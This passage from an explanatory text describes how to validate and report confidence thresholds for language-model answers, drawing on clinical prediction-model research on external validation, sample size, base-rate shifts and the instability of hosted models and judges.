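| Fresh answers to the same questions | The result does not depend on one lucky run | New questions |
| A new benchmark for the same task | The rule works on questions that other people wrote and graded | Other tasks and subjects |
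| A new domain | The signal does not depend on one subject or format | Other domains |
| A new answering model | The signal does not depend on one model's habits | Later models |
| A live setting | The rule works on the questions that users really ask | Other users and later periods |

A test lower in the table doesn't include the ones above it. For example, a test with a new model on the old questions provides no evidence about new domains. Some tests change several things at once. *SIEVES* changed both the questions and the answering model. A success in such a test applies to the combined change, but a failure doesn't show which change caused it.

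If a rule fails on a random split, the original claim was probably wrong even for the source domain, but if it fails only in a new domain, the claim may still be true in the source domain.

Random splits are the weakest of these tests. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against them, although researchers often present them as a strength. Splitting a small dataset leaves too few cases to build and test a model, and in a large dataset there is little overfitting for a split to detect. Researchers can also keep splitting the data until they get a result they like.

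Testing on a random split can miss a model's reliance on associations that are the same in both parts of the split. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a model for detecting hip fractures whose AUROC was 0.78 on X-rays held back at random. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in similar patients, and to 0.52 when they also matched the images on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. The model had apparently learned which patients and scanners went with fractures.

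Medical researchers call a test on similar data a test of reproducibility, and a test on deliberately different data a test of transportability. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) recommends measuring how closely the two datasets are related, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) repeats this advice. One way is to train a classifier to predict which dataset each case came from. If the classifier can hardly distinguish two benchmarks, success on the second shows little more than success on a random split of the first would.

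### What to freeze

Riley and colleagues define external validation as applying a model "as originally specified", without refitting it. For a confidence gate, the specification has to cover at least five things:

- **The signal**, including the number of samples and the way the software combines them.
- **The threshold.**
- **The exclusions**, such as answers that the software cannot read.
- **The labels**, including the reference answers and any prompt for a judge model.
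- **The prompts** for the answer and for the confidence score.

The criterion for success belongs in the plan too, and it should not depend on the base rate unless the operator's needs do.

Exclusions that look harmless can change the result. Suppose the software cannot read ten of the 100 contract answers, and all ten are wrong. Dropping them raises the base rate from 70% to 78% without any change in the model. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* applied a frozen model to 328 of 722 eligible local patients with sepsis. The rest were excluded because their records were incomplete, and patients with complete records may differ from the others.

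Researchers often choose a new threshold on the target data and report the accuracy it achieves. This tests only how well the scores rank the answers. If every score in the contract example were halved, a researcher could lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.375, accept the same 64 answers, and report a perfect replication, even though the original threshold would accept none of them.

When a researcher re-chooses a threshold because it reaches the target accuracy, that accuracy is partly a result of the search. The coverage at that accuracy is the informative result, and it depends on both the ranking and the base rate. It is worth reporting, but separately from the result for the frozen threshold. If the new threshold is meant for use, it needs to be tested on another set of answers.

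### What to report

A replication can separate most base-rate effects from changes in the signal by reporting how many correct and wrong answers the gate accepted and how many of each it withheld. When the base rate in the contract example fell to 40%, accepted accuracy dropped from 87.5% to 67%, although the gate accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers as before. Readers could work this out from the four counts, but from the two accuracy figures alone they might conclude that the signal had got worse. The counts also give the base rate and the coverage, but not the AUROC, which requires the individual scores and shows whether a different threshold might work better.

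A complete report would include the base rate, both acceptance rates, the likelihood ratio, the AUROC and the coverage for both the source and the target. Researchers could also use the source's likelihood ratio to predict the accepted accuracy at the target's base rate, then report how far the actual accuracy is from the prediction.

If anyone will read the scores as probabilities, the report needs a calibration curve too. Riley and colleagues recommend a smooth curve fitted to individual cases, because researchers who group the cases can hide errors by changing the number of groups.

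The average score can also help identify a shift. For example, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a model for kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals that increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while its AUROC stayed around 0.75. A falling base rate would cause such overestimates, but the patients' ages and medications also changed.

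The other, EuroSCORE, predicts deaths after heart surgery. Over about ten years in Britain and Ireland, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. A pure base-rate shift can't explain this, because a lower death rate alone would have lowered the average prediction. Surgeons were operating on older patients, and more of them survived. The AUROC showed no steady decline, so reporting it alone would have hidden the growing overprediction.

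### Precision depends on the rarer class

Large benchmarks can give imprecise results if one class is rare. In the text-to-SQL replication on Spider, there were 910 correct answers and 73 wrong ones. The gate withheld 26 of the wrong answers, or 36%. The standard error of that share is

√(0.356 × 0.644 / 73) = 0.056

so the 95% margin is about 11 points either way, from 25% to 47%. The gate also withheld 8.8% of the correct answers, with a margin of less than two points. Halving the margin for the wrong answers would take four times as many of them, or 292. At the same error rate, researchers would have to grade almost 4,000 answers to find that many.

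Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) studied this problem in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by repeatedly drawing samples from a large medical dataset and testing six published models on them. They recommend at least 100 cases with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. A share near 36% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points with 100 wrong answers and seven with 200. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found in *External validation of clinical prediction models* that calculating the sample size by simulation was more reliable than such rules of thumb.

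The frailty study had 85 outcomes among its 328 patients. Its AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.83, and the paper calls its estimates imprecise.

Generating more answers to the same questions is a poor substitute for new questions. If a model answers each of Spider's questions ten times, it may give 730 wrong answers instead of 73, but many will repeat the same mistake with a similar score, so the margin would shrink by much less than the formula suggests. Questions about the same database can also share errors, so researchers should calculate intervals by resampling whole databases instead of single questions.

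### One benchmark is one draw

A new benchmark shows how a signal performs in only one setting. Grading more answers from that benchmark doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation between settings.

van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, measured this variation for 469 models that predict the course of heart disease. A preprint of the study, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction* (2024), gives the number of external validations as 1,603. The AUROC of a single model typically varied between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A model with an average of 0.70 could therefore have a true AUROC anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80 in a particular hospital.

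If confidence signals varied by the same amount, the difference in AUROC between two settings would have a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or 0.07. A signal that scored 0.75 on one new benchmark could then plausibly score from roughly 0.61 to 0.89 on the next, even if the first result had no sampling error. Some signals clearly vary more than this. The TruthfulQA probe for Qwen2-7B ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 on four other datasets.

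Performance in a new setting can fall well outside the confidence interval around an average. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a meta-analysis of 34 reports, gives an average AUROC of 0.913 with a confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval, which estimates the range to expect in a new setting, runs from 0.660 to 0.983. Some of that spread arises because the reports cover different models. But a single model for predicting Covid-19 deaths, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, also had a wide prediction interval, from 0.63 to 0.87.

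Part of this variation comes from the mix of cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a test of 104 heart-disease models. Their median AUROC fell from 0.76 in their original data to 0.64 in new data, or 0.68 after adjusting for differences between the patients. About a third of the drop therefore came from the new patients being more alike, which made them harder to rank. Answers are likewise harder to rank when all the questions are equally difficult.

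Suppose researchers choose six domains at random and a frozen rule succeeds in all of them. If the rule fails in a share *p* of all domains, the chance of six successes is (1 − *p*)⁶. That chance is 5% when *p* is 39%, so the rule could still fail in more than a third of domains. After a success in only one domain, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 95% on *p*. The bound falls below 10% only after 29 successes without a failure, and below 5% only after 59.

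These bounds require a random sample of domains, but researchers don't choose benchmarks at random. They prefer public datasets with short answers that are easy to grade, which excludes documents such as a company's supplier contracts. Developers may also have used the same datasets to design the signal or train the model. The bias could go in either direction, because some benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA, contain questions chosen for their difficulty. Six successes on public benchmarks may therefore be weaker evidence about a company's own documents than the 39% bound implies, or occasionally stronger.

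Researchers who already have several datasets can estimate how much the results vary between them by leaving out each dataset in turn, developing the rule on the others and testing it on the one left out. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, recommends this because the result of a single validation can depend heavily on the choice of data. This procedure doesn't replace a frozen test, because the researchers have seen all the datasets before settling on a method.

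### Whether any model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no number of successful tests justifies calling a model "validated" without qualification. Their reasons are that patients differ between places, people measure the same things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time.

They support the first reason with a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of patients had malignant tumours, and 10% did elsewhere. Every model ranked patients better at the specialist centres. For the second reason, they cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on only 52. EuroSCORE is one of their examples of the third. All three reasons apply to confidence signals, because questions, graders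 and answering models also vary.

Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation "only a snapshot" and say that even good results from dozens of places would not guarantee success in the next. They also criticise the habit of declaring a model valid because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, which they say has no scientific basis. They question journals that require an external validation in every paper on a new model, because authors may respond by reporting one favourable setting.

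Taken literally, their conclusion applies to any empirical claim about the future, so it gives no reason to distrust one model more than another. It is useful in practice because it requires people to say where and when a model worked. Two months earlier, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) had made a similar proposal in *Targeted validation*, which was to call a model "valid for" a named population and setting. A model to detect heart attacks at a Manchester hospital needs a test on that hospital's patients, and a London hospital needs its own test. Tests in Australia would provide little evidence about how the model performs at either hospital.

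This can also make validation easier. If the original dataset is large and represents the intended users, Sperrin and colleagues think a careful internal validation may be enough. By the same reasoning, a company that will use its gate only on supplier contracts gains more from a good sample of those contracts than from six public benchmarks. However, any test comes before the use it is meant to justify, so a gap in time always remains.

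*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* proposes validating a model locally before every deployment and at regular intervals afterwards, instead of validating it externally. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues doubt that we should expect a model affected by how a hospital operates to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. At a new site, staff would first run the model without acting on its output and compare that output with what happened.

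Local tests are the better guide for an operator who has the data. For someone choosing between two signals before collecting any, a signal that has worked in several domains is a safer first choice than one that has worked in only one. Riley and colleagues similarly write that more successful validations make success in untested settings more likely. This is compatible with the finding of van Leeuwen and colleagues that further validations do not reduce the uncertainty, because more validations improve the estimate of a model's average performance and of how much it varies but do not reduce the variation itself.

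In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) accept that validation is never finished, but they are more worried that researchers seldom attempt it. They describe PHREND, certified software for choosing multiple sclerosis treatments, which to their knowledge has had little external validation. They also distinguish accuracy from usefulness. To show that PHREND raises the success rate of treatment from 65% to 70%, a trial would need 1,380 patients in each group and could take four years. Similarly, replicating a gate's acceptance rates doesn't show that the gate saves a company money, because the savings also depend on what reviewers do with the withheld answers.

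### When the model or the grader changes

Many companies use hosted models, which run on a provider's servers and are requested by name. A customer can keep requesting the same name but can't prevent changes to the software and hardware behind it.

*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) tests how long one finding about confidence lasted. The finding came from a version of chess in which a player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. At each turn, the model gives the probability that each of the opponent's pieces now has that role. Joshi takes the squared error of these probabilities and subtracts that of a guesser who treats all the opponent's pieces as equally likely, so a positive difference means the model did worse.

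An earlier study found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly at this. Joshi repeated the test with new games and the original setup, and the model was again worse than the guesser, by 0.053. He then rebuilt the setup and compared the two versions on the same day under the same model name. The difference was 0.043 lower with the rebuilt version. He had changed six parts of the setup at once, so he could not say which was responsible.

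With the rebuilt setup, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was still worse than the guesser, by 0.024 and 0.026 under two output-length limits. Gemini 3.7 was slightly better than the guesser, by 0.013 and 0.010. The original finding therefore replicated but did not extend to the next model tested. The two models belong to different product tiers, so their results may differ for reasons other than the newer release. Each model also chose how many pieces to name, which makes the sizes of the differences hard to compare.

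Even one model under one name can give different results for identical requests. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to study whether a judge model could predict from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They never started the main study because the judge did not meet the stability requirements in their pre-registered plan. When it ranked the same candidates again in the same period, the median rank correlation was 0.40, but the plan required 0.90. In a second campaign, agreement between identical requests repeated the next day was 0.78, below the required 0.99.

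Later tests suggest that elapsed time was not the main cause, since agreement was about 0.80 whether the repeats came on the same day or on another. Four providers had similar problems, with medians from 0.74 to 0.88. A known cause is that servers process many customers' requests together, and small numerical differences between these batches can change the output. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this, it was stable until other requests arrived at the same time, which raised disagreement more than eightfold.

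Their task was close to a worst case, because the judge had to rank candidates whose scores were almost identical. Grading a clearly wrong answer should be more stable. The same difficulty arises at a gate when an answer scores near the threshold, where a tiny change can turn an acceptance into a referral. Zhu and Zhang made 52,988 requests, and calculate that a pilot with about 2% as many would have shown that neither stability requirement was achievable. They recommend measuring a judge's own variation before freezing any criterion that depends on it.

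For a grader that marks answers right or wrong, this takes only a second round of grading. Suppose each round errs with probability *p*, the errors are random and independent, and the two rounds disagree on 10% of answers. Then 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.10, so *p* is about 5%. By Ielanskyi and colleagues' formula, this error rate would reduce an AUROC of 0.83 to about 0.80 on a dataset with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Repeated grading can't detect a mistake that the grader makes every time, so a person still has to check some of the labels.

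Confidence scores can also change when the model, answers and labels stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probability for five open models on four question sets. They calculated each answer's token probability after different prompts, including the bare question and the original prompt that had produced the answer and asked for a confidence score.

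| | AUROC | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | not compared |

Stated confidence therefore ranks answers better than one version of the token probability and worse than the other. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of text clearly changed which signal was better. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. Just asking for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, removed the average advantage of stated confidence.

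A threshold of 0.5 would be almost meaningless without the scoring prompt. If a prompt produces an average score of 0.15, at most 30% of answers can reach the threshold, but if it produces an average of 0.73, at least 46% must. Two teams using different prompts could therefore accept very different shares of answers, even with the same model, answers and threshold.

The base rate also affects this comparison. Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 cases where the models answered more than half the questions correctly, and in none of the cases where they answered fewer than half correctly. A scoring prompt chosen for good calibration on an easy benchmark could therefore be the worse calibrated of the two on a hard one.
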